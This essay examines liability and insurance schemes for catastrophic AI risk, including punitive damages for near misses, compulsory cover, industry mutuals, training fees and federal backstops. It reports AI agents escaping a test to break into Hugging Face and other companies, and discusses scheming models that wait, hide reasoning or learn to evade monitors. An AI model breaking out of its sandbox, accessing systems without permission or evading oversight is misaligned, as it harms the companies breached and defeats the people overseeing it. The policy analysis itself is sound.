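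These awards could change the result of the earlier example, in which a safer training method cost $700 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.4% to 0.3%. Under ordinary damages, the method saved the developer only $25 million a year if a court could collect $100 billion. Suppose the developer also has a 5% yearly chance of a near miss, the safer method cuts that chance by a quarter too, and courts always hold the developer liable for near misses. R is $4 billion, so each award is $80 billion. The safer method reduces the developer's expected punitive damages from $4 billion a year to $3 billion, and the $1 billion saving is more than the method costs.

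This depends heavily on the victims winning. If they won only one case in four, the award would have to be $320 billion to have the same effect. But a court could still collect only $100 billion, so the developer's saving would fall to about $310 million a year.

### Which precautions the award would encourage

Weil told AXRP that courts should also consider how much the steps a developer would take to prevent the small harm would reduce the uninsurable risk. Courts would award more when those steps would reduce that risk more, so they would not impose the full award after every accident.

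For example, suppose an AI agent told to pay a company's bills moves money out of an account it has no permission to use. If the cheapest way to prevent this is to block the agent from that account, punitive damages should be small, because the block wouldn't reduce other dangers. They should be large if the best way is to repair the training tasks that taught the agent to ignore restrictions, because that might also prevent something much worse.

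Of the four training choices, repairing faulty tasks fits this condition best, because Anthropic's experiment linked such tasks to misconduct well beyond them. Limiting long autonomous tasks might qualify too, since OpenAI's long-running model kept trying to get past restrictions. Keeping written reasoning out of the reward fits badly because it prevents few small incidents by itself. Its main benefit is that people can still see what a model is planning.

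An award can also encourage precautions unrelated to training. If a model escapes from a test, the cheapest remedy may be to isolate the test computers better. A court could reasonably make a large award in such a case, because better isolation would reduce the danger from other escapes. But the developer might respond by improving only its isolation, without changing how it trains its models.

### Recklessness and the Constitution

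American courts normally award punitive damages only against a defendant that acted maliciously or recklessly. In California, victims must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil claim. Weil thinks victims could seldom prove malice or recklessness in cases of AI harm.

Internal documents can sometimes supply the proof. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes how a California jury awarded punitive damages against Meta after seeing evidence of what the company knew and how deliberately it had designed its platforms. In the hospital case, evidence of the engineers' proposal and the managers' refusal might have a similar effect.

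Weil would drop the requirement. He thinks punitive damages exist to correct for ordinary damages that are too low to deter, and ordinary damages can be too low even when nobody was malicious. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a related argument in 1998, for defendants who often escape liability. Courts did not follow them, and Weil told AXRP not to expect courts to follow him either. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he adds that courts have no way to drop the requirement for AI alone. He therefore thinks legislation is the more likely route.

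Even if a statute removed the recklessness requirement, the Supreme Court's due process limits on punitive damages would still apply. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected $145 million of punitive damages on top of $1 million of ordinary damages, and said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be valid. The ratio is 200 to 1 in Weil's clinical trial, and 2,000 to 1 for a $20 billion award after an incident that did $10 million of harm. If a court allowed only nine times the harm, the award would be $90 million, and the developer would expect to pay $4.5 million a year for a risk that costs everyone else $1 billion.

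Weil points out that some precedents allow high ratios of punitive to compensatory damages. The most useful to him is probably *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million of punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because the victim could have lost millions if TXO's scheme had worked. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case. Nearly all the people in Weil's calculation are outside the case and have not been harmed. No court seems to have awarded damages for the expected cost of a catastrophe that never occurred. Weil told AXRP that a statute might help with due process because it would give developers advance notice.

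*Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report from the Institute for Law & AI, also recommends expanding punitive damages to deal with catastrophic, uninsurable risks. Weil is a fellow of the institute, so the report is not fully independent support.

### Asking a jury for the probability of a catastrophe

In the clinical trial example, jurors would have to decide whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.2%, 0.002% or nothing. Each side would bring experts, and experts on AI disagree about such numbers by far more than a factor of ten. Jurors would also have to estimate how likely the near miss was, because the award depends on both probabilities.

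Weil accepts that this is a formidable problem but says every other policy has it too. A regulator needs at least a rough idea of the danger to require a precaution, and it has to decide before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury knows how the system failed. Researchers might also test the failed system to see how much worse the incident could have been.

He also argues that juries need only be right on average. If some awards are too high and others too low, a developer planning its training still faces roughly the right expected cost. But a developer can't pay an award larger than its assets, so the high errors don't fully offset the low ones. Suppose the correct award is $20 billion, but half of juries award $1 billion and half award $39 billion. The average award is correct, but a company that can pay at most $20 billion expects to pay only $10.5 billion.

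The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. The more features an incident had from a checklist of dangerous ones, the larger the award would be. Weil told AXRP that he finds the weights arbitrary and that many of the features are matters of degree. He would welcome a better formula, and a legislature could require juries to use one, but he doesn't think anyone yet knows how to write it.

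### Whether an insurer could pay

California, New York and some other states generally forbid insurers from paying a customer's punitive damages, so that the punishment falls on the wrongdoer. Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, allows this coverage, and some companies buy it from insurers in Bermuda.

A ban on insuring punitive damages removes moral hazard, since the developer has to pay the award itself. But it also gives insurers no reason to examine the developer's training or charge more for a dangerous method. This weakens Weil's reply to Daniel Filan, who asked in an AXRP interview what use the proposal would be if a company's leaders didn't believe in catastrophic risk. Weil answered that the law should also require liability insurance, so that a more cautious insurer would have to agree to take the risk. Where the law forbids insurers to pay a $20 billion punitive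 award, they have no reason to include it in the premium. A legislature that adopted both punitive damages and the insurance requirement would need to lift the ban.

Trout thinks no company could put together more than $20 billion of commercial cover, so a single award could use up all of it.

### A model that waits

The proposal depends on small failures happening before large ones. If a scheming model waits until it can succeed, the first incident may be the catastrophe, and courts will have had no earlier lawsuit in which to award punitive damages for the risk.

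The formula shows how quickly the deterrent weakens. In the table, the uninsurable risk is again $1 billion a year (a 0.1% annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe), and a court can collect at most $100 billion.

| Yearly chance of a near miss | Award needed | What the developer expects to pay each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $100 million |
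| 0.01% | $10 trillion | $10 million |

The developer pays for the full risk only if near misses are at least ten times as likely as the catastrophe, because the catastrophe would cause ten times more damage than a court could collect. If the AI is a patient, capable schemer, near misses could well be less likely than the catastrophe.

Weil replied on AXRP that courts don't need many near misses. If the law is clear, developers only have to expect that a dangerous system would probably produce one before it caused a catastrophe. He also argues that some systems will have short-term or narrow goals, like the one in the clinical trial, whose only goal was to finish the study and for which getting caught afterwards might not have mattered.

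He also argues that waiting is risky for a scheming model because its developer might change its aims during further training. The model might therefore act early and fail. A failed attempt to take over a company's computers would harm some people, and they could sue.

His best reply is that a developer can't tell in advance whether it will get a model that would never reveal itself or a very similar one that might, so it has a reason to guard against both. This reply holds if the same precautions help with both kinds of model, as they might if repairing training tasks made any hidden aim less likely. It fails if the cheapest precautions catch only clumsy models. Better monitoring, for example, could stop most failed attempts without affecting a model that could avoid the monitors.

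Nobody knows how often a scheming model would cause smaller failures before a catastrophic one. In his 2024 article, Weil saw no strong reason to think that such warnings would be rare, but he conceded that developers and insurers might rationally take too much risk if they could be confident of avoiding these smaller failures. In an online discussion, he said that liability deters large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones, and that it was unclear whether any politically viable policy would do much about large incidents that are not.

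This gap may grow as models improve. A more capable model should be better at judging whether an attempt would succeed, so fewer of its attempts would fail in public. Punitive damages could therefore deter recklessness in today's agents reasonably well but do little about scheming in later models.

### Fewer incidents, but the same danger

A $20 billion award gives a developer a strong reason to prevent incidents that could lead to a lawsuit, but there may be cheaper ways to do that than making the model safer. Weil told AXRP he was worried that developers would remove small failures without solving the underlying problem.

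Suppose the developer facing a $20 billion award has two options. The first is to train the model on every incident its monitors catch until they stop catching any. This costs $20 million a year and cuts the chance of a near miss from 5% to 1%, but the chance of a catastrophe stays the same because the model has only learned to avoid the monitors. The second is to spend $200 million a year repairing faulty tasks, which halves the chances of a near miss and of a catastrophe.

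| Change | Expected punitive damages if every award is $20 billion | Expected punitive damages if courts adjust the award correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Train on caught incidents | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Repair faulty tasks | $500 million | $500 million |

If every award is $20 billion, the first change costs $20 million and saves $800 million. Repairing the tasks as well would then cost $200 million and save only another $100 million, so the developer doesn't repair them. A court that adjusted awards correctly would raise them to $100 billion for a company that had merely hidden its incidents. But the court would have to know why incidents had become rarer, which could be very hard to establish.

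The developer could make the first change by letting graders mark down any break-in plan in the model's written reasoning. Liability would then have encouraged the developer to abandon one of the four training choices.

Weil acknowledges this problem and responds that the formula should give heavy weight to his condition about overlapping precautions. If the cheapest way to prevent an incident does nothing to prevent the catastrophe, the punitive award should be close to zero. That would remove the incentive to hide such incidents, but also the incentive to repair the tasks that caused them. The condition therefore makes the proposal safer mainly by making it apply to fewer cases.

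Developers can also keep quiet about past incidents. Anthropic found three break-ins by its models only after it reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The AI Ethics Brief 196*. A company that expected each discovery to cost it $20 billion might decide not to look, and SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for not reporting an incident would do little to change that decision. But if a developer were caught hiding an incident, a jury would have good evidence of malice.

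### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets apparently linked to such tests. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies, and the reported harm was mainly the unauthorised access itself. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) reports that a Meta model also breached one company during a test, again with unauthorised access as the main harm.

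Hugging Face had the best claim for damages but chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and for $100 million of computing power to build better defences (Jacobs, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). Delangue said his company, with about 200 employees, had neither the resources nor the wish for a long legal fight with a leading developer (iXBT, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, 2026). He described the talks with OpenAI as good, but no settlement has been announced. Nobody appears to have sued Anthropic or Meta over their incidents.

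Settlements are a serious practical weakness in a system that relies on lawsuits. A $20 billion award would make suing more attractive, but victims may also be customers or business partners of the developer, and the developer could pay them to settle before a jury considered the wider risk.

Two other parties did sue OpenAI. One, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, filed a claim in September. The group says the break-in harmed it by forcing it to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. It wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and change how the company develops AI. OpenAI called the claim "completely without merit".

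California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, after the Hugging Face hack. More than a dozen state attorneys general had already asked the company to preserve documents (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Bonta alleges misleading statements, unfair business practices and a public nuisance. He wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. By mid-November, no court had ruled on the state's claims or fined OpenAI over the hack.

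California is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly reported only 27 incidents. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count many more violations, and the profits at stake could be much larger, but neither remedy would charge OpenAI for the expected cost of a catastrophe.

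The public nuisance claim comes closer to Weil's idea. California argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A judge who accepted this would consider harm that hadn't yet happened when deciding whether to order safer testing, but not when deciding how much OpenAI should pay.

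Whether the July break-in was a near miss depends on which catastrophe a court considers. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, argues that the same escape could have done more damage than any developer could pay for if the agents had attacked critical infrastructure, and suggests that courts consider punitive damages in such a case. He concedes that the risk may have been small, because it seems the agents were seeking only the answers to their test. A jury that put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would start from $100 million in punitive damages and then adjust for how likely the near miss was.

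The break-in was probably not scheming in the strict sense. Some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment, so the most obvious way to prevent the break-in would have been to isolate the environment better. A large punitive award might therefore have done little to make training safer.

A victim would also have to prove that OpenAI was reckless. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs of earlier escapes in the weeks before the attack. Which of the two it did could decide a claim for punitive damages, because a company that misses a warning may only have been careless, while one that sees it and carries on may have been reckless. After July, every developer will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen an escape, so the first break-in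 could matter most as evidence in a lawsuit over a later one.

Weil also considers treating AI agents more like employees, whose employer must usually pay for wrongs they commit while doing their jobs. That rule would probably have made OpenAI liable in July, because its agents were working on an assigned task. But Weil notes that it probably wouldn't cover a model pursuing its own aim, acquired in training, much as a nightclub isn't liable for a bouncer who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Victims of a scheming model would therefore have to rely on strict liability or prove that the developer was careless.

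## Compulsory cover, industry mutuals and government charges

Courts can award punitive damages only after somebody has been hurt. A government could make developers pay earlier, by requiring them to buy insurance or by charging them for the risks they take. The United States has partly taken this approach to nuclear power since 1957, and most plans for AI copy some part of what it did.

### Three layers of nuclear insurance

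When the nuclear industry began, no private insurer would cover a power plant. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which now splits the cost of an accident into three layers. Trout and colleagues give round figures for them:

1. The plant's operator buys about $500 million of private insurance.
2. If the damage is greater, all the country's operators together pay up to about $13 billion more.
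3. The government takes responsibility for anything beyond that.

Operators pay nothing towards the second layer until an accident happens. Each then owes a charge, called a retrospective premium, for every reactor it runs. The United States has just under 100 reactors, so $13 billion comes to roughly $140 million per reactor.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes the operator's liability as strict, exclusive and limited. The operator alone pays, up to a fixed total, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. Exclusive liability makes insurance easier to find, because insurers can commit all their money to one policy instead of covering the operator, the builder and the valve maker separately for the same accident.

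Insurance companies pooled their money in American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) to provide the first layer of cover. ANI has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff, who regularly inspect the plants and share their reports and recommendations with the operators. ANI uses each inspection to calculate an Engineering Rating Factor, which raises or lowers that plant's premium. An operator that neglects its pumps may therefore pay a higher premium long before any accident occurs.

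The operators set up two institutions after Three Mile Island. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects plants and spreads good practice. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual, an insurer that the operators own, and it requires its members to belong to INPO. An operator that lost its INPO membership would therefore risk losing some of its insurance.

The retrospective premium gives operators one reason to care about each other's safety, because a company with one reactor owes the same $140 million whether the accident happens at its own plant or someone else's. The newsletter writer Reddy argues that INPO emerged partly because operators realised that another company's negligence could cost them money.

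### Whether it made reactors safer

American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another serious core accident. Insurers in 1981 seemed to be assuming a rate of one per 400 reactor-years, which would have produced about ten. By the rule of three, the record is hard to reconcile with any rate above one per 1,300 reactor-years. Either the reactors became much safer or the insurers had overestimated the risk.

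Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* reports that the industry's safety record improved markedly after INPO began work, but much of that improvement may have had other causes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, also tightened its rules on training and control rooms after Three Mile Island. Every operator joined INPO, so there is no group of American reactors under the NRC alone to compare with the rest. Price-Anderson had been in force for 22 years before the accident, so the later improvement is weak evidence for the Act itself.

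Trout's best example of INPO's power has the same difficulty. INPO went to the board of the company that ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and to the NRC, with warnings the company had ignored. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But the NRC had already shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, so the board would have taken such warnings seriously from almost any source.

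Evidence from other industries supports the general idea a little better. Trout cites studies in which insurance seems to have reduced large pollution accidents, such as leaks from underground storage tanks. For small, frequent pollution, the studies he cites found that insurance helped slightly at best and sometimes made companies less careful. This supports his decision to focus on catastrophes, but the comparison with AI is limited because inspectors knew how to recognize a leaking tank.

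### The objection to a liability cap

The first two layers would cover $13.5 billion of a $100 billion accident, leaving victims or taxpayers with the other $86.5 billion. Critics call this a subsidy, and an operator that doesn't have to pay for the worst accidents has less reason to prevent them.

The government charged for its promise, but the fee did little for safety because it was a fixed rate multiplied by a plant's maximum power output. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that a careful operator therefore paid as much as a careless one with a plant of the same size.

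Trout defends a cap on the grounds that a company's liability is already limited to what it owns. If a law sets the cap well above that amount and makes the company insure up to it, the company is responsible for more than before. Trout and colleagues add that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net income. This argument is weaker because any insurer makes money until the disaster it insures against happens.

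For AI, Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. In the earlier money example, a developer certain to owe $200 billion after a disaster would save $200 million a year by using the safer training method, which is less than the method's $700 million cost. A developer certain to owe the full $1 trillion, and able to pay it, would save $1 billion, so the method would be worth using. Trout's suggestion is a guess about how companies behave. If it is wrong, a $200 billion cap could lead the developer in this example to reject a safer method that it would use if it had to pay the full $1 trillion.

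### Six plans for AI

| Plan | Who pays, and when | What sets the price | How a training choice could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cover | A few frontier developers, in advance | The insurer's model of the risk | The insurer could require it or offer a discount |
| Industry mutual | Its members, in advance and perhaps again after a loss | Rules that the members agree | Members could require it of each other |
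| Government indemnity | Developers of large models, before each training run | The computing used and experts' estimates of the risk | The survey would have to ask about it |
| Shared residual liability | Other developers, after one cannot pay | The damages left unpaid | Competitors could press for it |
| Catastrophe bonds | Developers pay investors in advance, and investors pay after a disaster | The bond market and a safety index | The index would have to measure it |
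| Federal backstop | Developers and insurers first, then taxpayers | Undecided | Congress could make it a condition |

### Compulsory cover for a few developers

Trout compares two laws that would make AI companies buy insurance. The one he rejects would apply to many companies and many kinds of harm, with coverage limits of around $100 million and many exclusions. He expects insurers to compete for this business on price and learn about the risk only as claims come in. The largest developers would comply by using captives (insurers they own), and little would change.

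His preferred law would apply only to the few developers at the frontier. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure and harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The insurer would need a high credit rating and could not exclude these risks or be a captive of the developer.

Insurers probably would not sell this much cover by choice, so Trout would have the government encourage developers to form a mutual, which would be cheaper because it returns its surplus to its members. If the developers failed to agree, the government would make insurance companies form a pool to cover them, as happened with ANI. Either way, there would probably be one insurer for the whole industry. Trout thinks that is an advantage, because an insurer with no competitors keeps the benefit of preventing accidents. He cites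 research on Swiss housing insurance showing that monopolies spent more on prevention.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related case for compulsory cover. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which tests cars, and they want honest results because they pay for the crashes. A certifier hired by a developer has no similar financial stake in honest results.

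When cover is compulsory, an insurer's threat to withdraw it is also far stronger than a threat to raise the premium. CSIS describes how the United States and its allies cut Iran's oil exports in 2012 by denying tankers liability insurance. Almost every major oil port requires that insurance, so the tankers had few places to unload. Similarly, a developer that could not legally train a model without a policy would give up a great deal of capability to keep its cover.

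But the insurer also has to want the safer training. In the earlier example, the safer method costs the developer $700 million a year and lowers the insurer's expected payments on a $2 billion policy by $500,000. If the insurer demanded the method, the developer could offer an extra $1 million in premium to avoid using it, and both would be better off than if the developer complied. A strict liability rule that made the developer certain to owe damages would raise the insurer's saving only to $2 million. Even under that rule, the policy limit would have to be $700 billion for the insurer's saving to match the developer's cost.

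An insurer with $2 billion at stake therefore has good reason to insist on cheap precautions, such as keeping records of what graders saw, but little reason to insist on expensive ones, such as shorter training tasks. Congress could make an expensive training choice a legal condition of cover, but the insurer would then be enforcing Congress's decision that the choice was worth the money.

### An insurer that the developers own

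Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose that frontier AI developers insure each other through a mutual. They argue that ordinary lawsuits are slow and usually end in a settlement that lawyers draft, without experts investigating what went wrong. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. Trout, Kvist and Dattani all have the commercial interest in AI insurance mentioned earlier.

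A review of this kind might have been useful after the Hugging Face break-in. Engineers from Anthropic and Google would have known what to ask OpenAI, and their companies, as fellow owners of the mutual, would have had a financial reason to ask. In his longer article, Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies have done with their own institutions. Trout and colleagues think the mutual would still need help from ordinary insurers but could not expect them to provide most of the money.

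Trout finds that most of the well-known cases of insurers improving safety involve industry mutuals. Even scholars who doubt that insurers generally improve safety accept that mutuals can. A mutual's members know the business, so they are harder to fool than an outside insurer, and they don't want to pay for each other's carelessness.

Members of a mutual are harder to persuade when safer training makes their models less capable. Suppose five equal developers voted on whether all of them must use the $700 million training method, which would lower each developer's yearly chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage point. If the mutual paid up to $20 billion after a disaster and courts held the developer liable one time in four, the mutual's expected payments would fall by $25 million a year. Each member's share of that saving would be $5 million, so all five would vote against the requirement.

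Two other effects could change the vote. Much of the $700 million might be business that a developer would lose to the other four if it acted alone. If $600 million were lost this way, a rule binding all five would cost each only $100 million. The members also share a reputation, so one developer's disaster could hurt the others. If it would reduce the value of each by $100 billion, the rule would save every member $400 million a year in losses from its competitors' disasters. All five would then vote yes, almost entirely for reasons other than the insurance. The mutual would mainly give them a way to make and enforce the agreement.

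Real developers are not equal, however. A company whose products depended on long autonomous tasks would lose the most from a limit on them, and a company that was behind might support the limit for that reason. Nuclear operators agreed more easily because most had local monopolies and could recover the cost of safety from their customers, so one company's caution didn't help another take its business.

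Large American law firms are a more encouraging comparison because they own mutuals together despite competing fiercely (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). But clients seldom choose a law firm for its procedures for avoiding malpractice, whereas customers often choose an AI model for its capability.

The members might even agree to keep standards low, because negligence law takes account of an industry's usual practice. Trout warns that an insurer covering the whole industry can keep claims down by ensuring that every customer meets the current standard and nobody raises it. If a mutual adopted shorter training tasks, future plaintiffs could hold its members to that standard. Strict liability would remove this problem, because the members would owe the same damages whatever the usual practice was.

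Of the four training choices, keeping written reasoning out of the reward would probably be the easiest for members to agree on. OpenAI and Anthropic already say they do it, and a mutual could check their logs. Peer review might expose faulty training tasks that every company had missed. A limit on long tasks would be the hardest to agree on.

### A fee for each training run

Under Trout's plan for disasters too large to insure privately, the government, rather than insurers, would promise to cover the damage. Developers would have to pay the government a fee before training any model above a certain size. A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do, and experts would estimate how likely each kind was in a yearly survey.

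If the fee were set correctly, this plan could make the safer method worth its cost to the developer, which none of the other plans can do. The developer in the money example has a 0.4% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. With one large training run a year, it would owe $4 billion, or almost 6% of its revenue. The safer method would lower the chance to 0.3% and the fee to $3 billion. The $1 billion saving is more than the method's $700 million cost, and it doesn't depend on a lawsuit succeeding or on how much a bankrupt company has left.

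But Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, the amount of computing used in training adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Two developers that used the same amount would pay the same fee even if only one had let graders read the model's reasoning. Trout criticizes the nuclear fees for the same fault. The fee also resembles the flat tax per barrel that pays for America's oil spill fund, and he says that tax does nothing to make oil companies careful. A fee on computing could still lead developers to train fewer or smaller models.

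Fees would reward a training choice only if the survey included a direct question about it. Such a question would fit Trout's proposal, which wants the survey to show developers which risks they must reduce to lower their fees. Getting truthful answers would still be a problem, because nobody can check them against past disasters.

For this he would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer earns money if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Its score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two:

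score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

Suppose the survey asks 100 experts whether limiting long autonomous tasks would cut the risk of a disaster by at least a quarter. They all predict that 25 will say yes and 75 will say no, but 40 say yes.

| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Score | Payment at $10,000 a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25% | 40% | 0.47 | $4,700 |
| No | 75% | 60% | −0.22 | −$2,200 |

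The government would deduct the loss from a basic fee. A second payment, which the table leaves out, rewards experts for accurately predicting the others' answers.

The method works because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who believes the answer is yes tends to expect more yes answers than an expert who doesn't, and so expects yes to be surprisingly common. An honest answer then earns the expert the most, as long as the expert thinks most of the others are honest too.

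Developers would have a reason to play down the risk, since they pay the fee. Trout would have independent experts greatly outnumber them, fine anyone who colluded, and perhaps ignore a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Under that last rule, a developer could still exaggerate the danger from its competitors. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

The Truth Serum would pay experts for their sincere opinions even when those opinions were wrong. If each expert's guess at the effect of a training choice were typically out by a factor of three, and the errors were independent, about 90 experts would be enough to tell a method that cut the risk by a quarter from one that did nothing. Asking 90 experts is far easier than waiting for tens of thousands of developer-years of claims. But experts on AI read the same papers. If they all trusted an experiment in which the model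 had recognised the tests, they would err in the same direction, and asking more of them wouldn't help.

The government would also have to check that the developer had used the method, and for that it would need the same training records an insurer would need.

Trout would return some of the money to the industry for safety research through quadratic financing. The total for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, of which $12 million would come from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula favours research that several developers want but each is tempted to leave to the others. It could help fund tests of training choices whose value nobody has yet measured, if developers wanted those tests.

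### When one developer cannot pay

Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes charging other AI developers after a disaster for any damages the responsible developer leaves unpaid. This scheme, described on Oxford Law Blogs as a shared residual liability regime, resembles the second layer of Price-Anderson. One of its aims is to give developers a reason to monitor each other instead of racing.

If each of five developers had $100 billion that a court could reach, the victims of a $1 trillion disaster could collect $500 billion instead of $100 billion. Little would change for the developer that caused the disaster, since it would lose everything anyway. The safer training method would still save that developer only $25 million a year, but it would also save each of the other four $25 million a year. Those four would have reason to press for the method, or even to contribute up to $100 million a year between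 them, but it costs $700 million.

They would also have no vote on how a competitor trained its models and no right to inspect its records. Friedman expects companies in this position to protect themselves by setting up a mutual, which would give them that vote and that right. Without a mutual, a reckless developer could bankrupt a careful one that had no way to stop it.

Catastrophe bonds, described earlier, would raise the money from investors instead. Under the AI Frontiers plan, developers would not vote on the safety index that affects what they pay, which is an advantage over a mutual. But someone would still have to decide whether the index should include training choices and how much weight to give each one.

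Trout and colleagues doubt that investors would work this out, because developers know much more than investors do. The bonds are also expensive, since investors must put up the whole sum at the start, and they supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. The bonds could add some money to another plan, but they would depend on the same audits and guesses about what makes a model safer.

### A federal backstop

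CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a version of Price-Anderson for AI. Developers would be responsible for roughly the first $500 million of a loss, an industry fund would pay the next few tens of billions, and the government would cover the rest. CSIS would collect data on AI incidents first, since Congress could not set sensible limits without it.

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes similar layers but would use the industry's fund for smaller, recurring losses. A proposal in AI Frontiers would adapt the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares insurers' losses from a terrorist attack. CSIS prefers the nuclear model because the terrorism programme works as a subsidy, and there is some evidence that it has created moral hazard.

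CSIS also wants the law to define exactly which failures would count, how large the losses must be and which official would decide. It cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over a $1.4 billion loss from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers said an exclusion for acts of war applied, and the case lasted until a settlement in January 2024. For AI, a definition that covered only a "model failure" might start a similar dispute if a model deliberately acted against everyone's wishes, because it arguably would not have malfunctioned.

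A government backstop would weaken a developer's incentive to use the safer method, even if the government never had to pay. CSIS overlooks this when it argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers can manage without it, as some scholars think they will. If the law capped a developer's liability at $30 billion, the safer method would save it at most $7.5 million a year in expected damages, compared with $25 million if it could lose $100 billion in court. Many developers may already expect a rescue, but a legal guarantee would remove their remaining doubt.

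Trout and colleagues suggest that, in return for the backstop, the government could set security requirements, or ask for more openness or a contribution to the cost. They also suggest that the government share summary results from classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private insurer could run. Those results would help insurers price the risk of misuse more than the risk of scheming. Congress could go further and offer the backstop only to developers that used particular training methods, but neither CSIS nor Trout and colleagues propose this.

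### Developers outside the scheme

A voluntary mutual would lose much of its value if one important developer stayed out. Lawfare reports that every major American developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the industry's existing forum. An outsider would benefit from the members' reputation and could sell the long, autonomous work that members had agreed to limit. In the voting example, the members' cost would rise from $100 million back towards $700 million as customers left for the outsider.

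A law can apply to every developer that does business in the United States, including foreign ones. The government could require insurance or a fee before a company sold access to a model, much as ports require insurance before a tanker docks. It would have less control over a model that a foreign company released for anyone to download. A fee on training would be easier to avoid than a fee on sales, because a developer could train in another country. Under shared residual liability, Congress would also have to decide whether American developers should pay for a disaster that a foreign competitor caused, which those developers would find hard to accept.

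In China, by contrast, four government bodies issued guidelines in March 2026 that treat insurance, backed by a national reserve, as a way to speed up the use of AI, according to CSIS. Chinese developers might therefore get cheaper cover while American ones had to accept new conditions. That possibility weakens the case for insurance less than the case for training rules that reduce capability. The leading developers could afford Trout's premiums, but they might not be able to accept the loss of capability.

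Requiring a $2 billion policy could keep a start-up out of the market, so Trout suggests that the required amount of cover could rise with the scale of a developer's activities.

### Private control and public regulation

Trout accepts that private safety rules could crowd out public ones. If a mutual hired the best experts and inspected every developer, Congress might see no need for a regulator of its own, and the government would learn little about the technology. CSIS shares some of this concern because insurers are unelected and have no duty to consider harm they won't have to pay for.

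He replies that the two can help each other. Private bodies often work best when companies fear that the government will step in if they fail. Insurers have also tested safety measures that the law later required, such as airbags. On the worry that insurers would lobby to weaken liability, he cites a study that found surprisingly little evidence that they influenced the changes to American tort law in the 1970s and 1980s.

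The nuclear example only partly supports his argument. INPO worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom, and no American agency has comparable routine authority over the training of AI models. An AI mutual would have more to contribute than INPO did, but it would have less regulatory support when a powerful member refused to cooperate.

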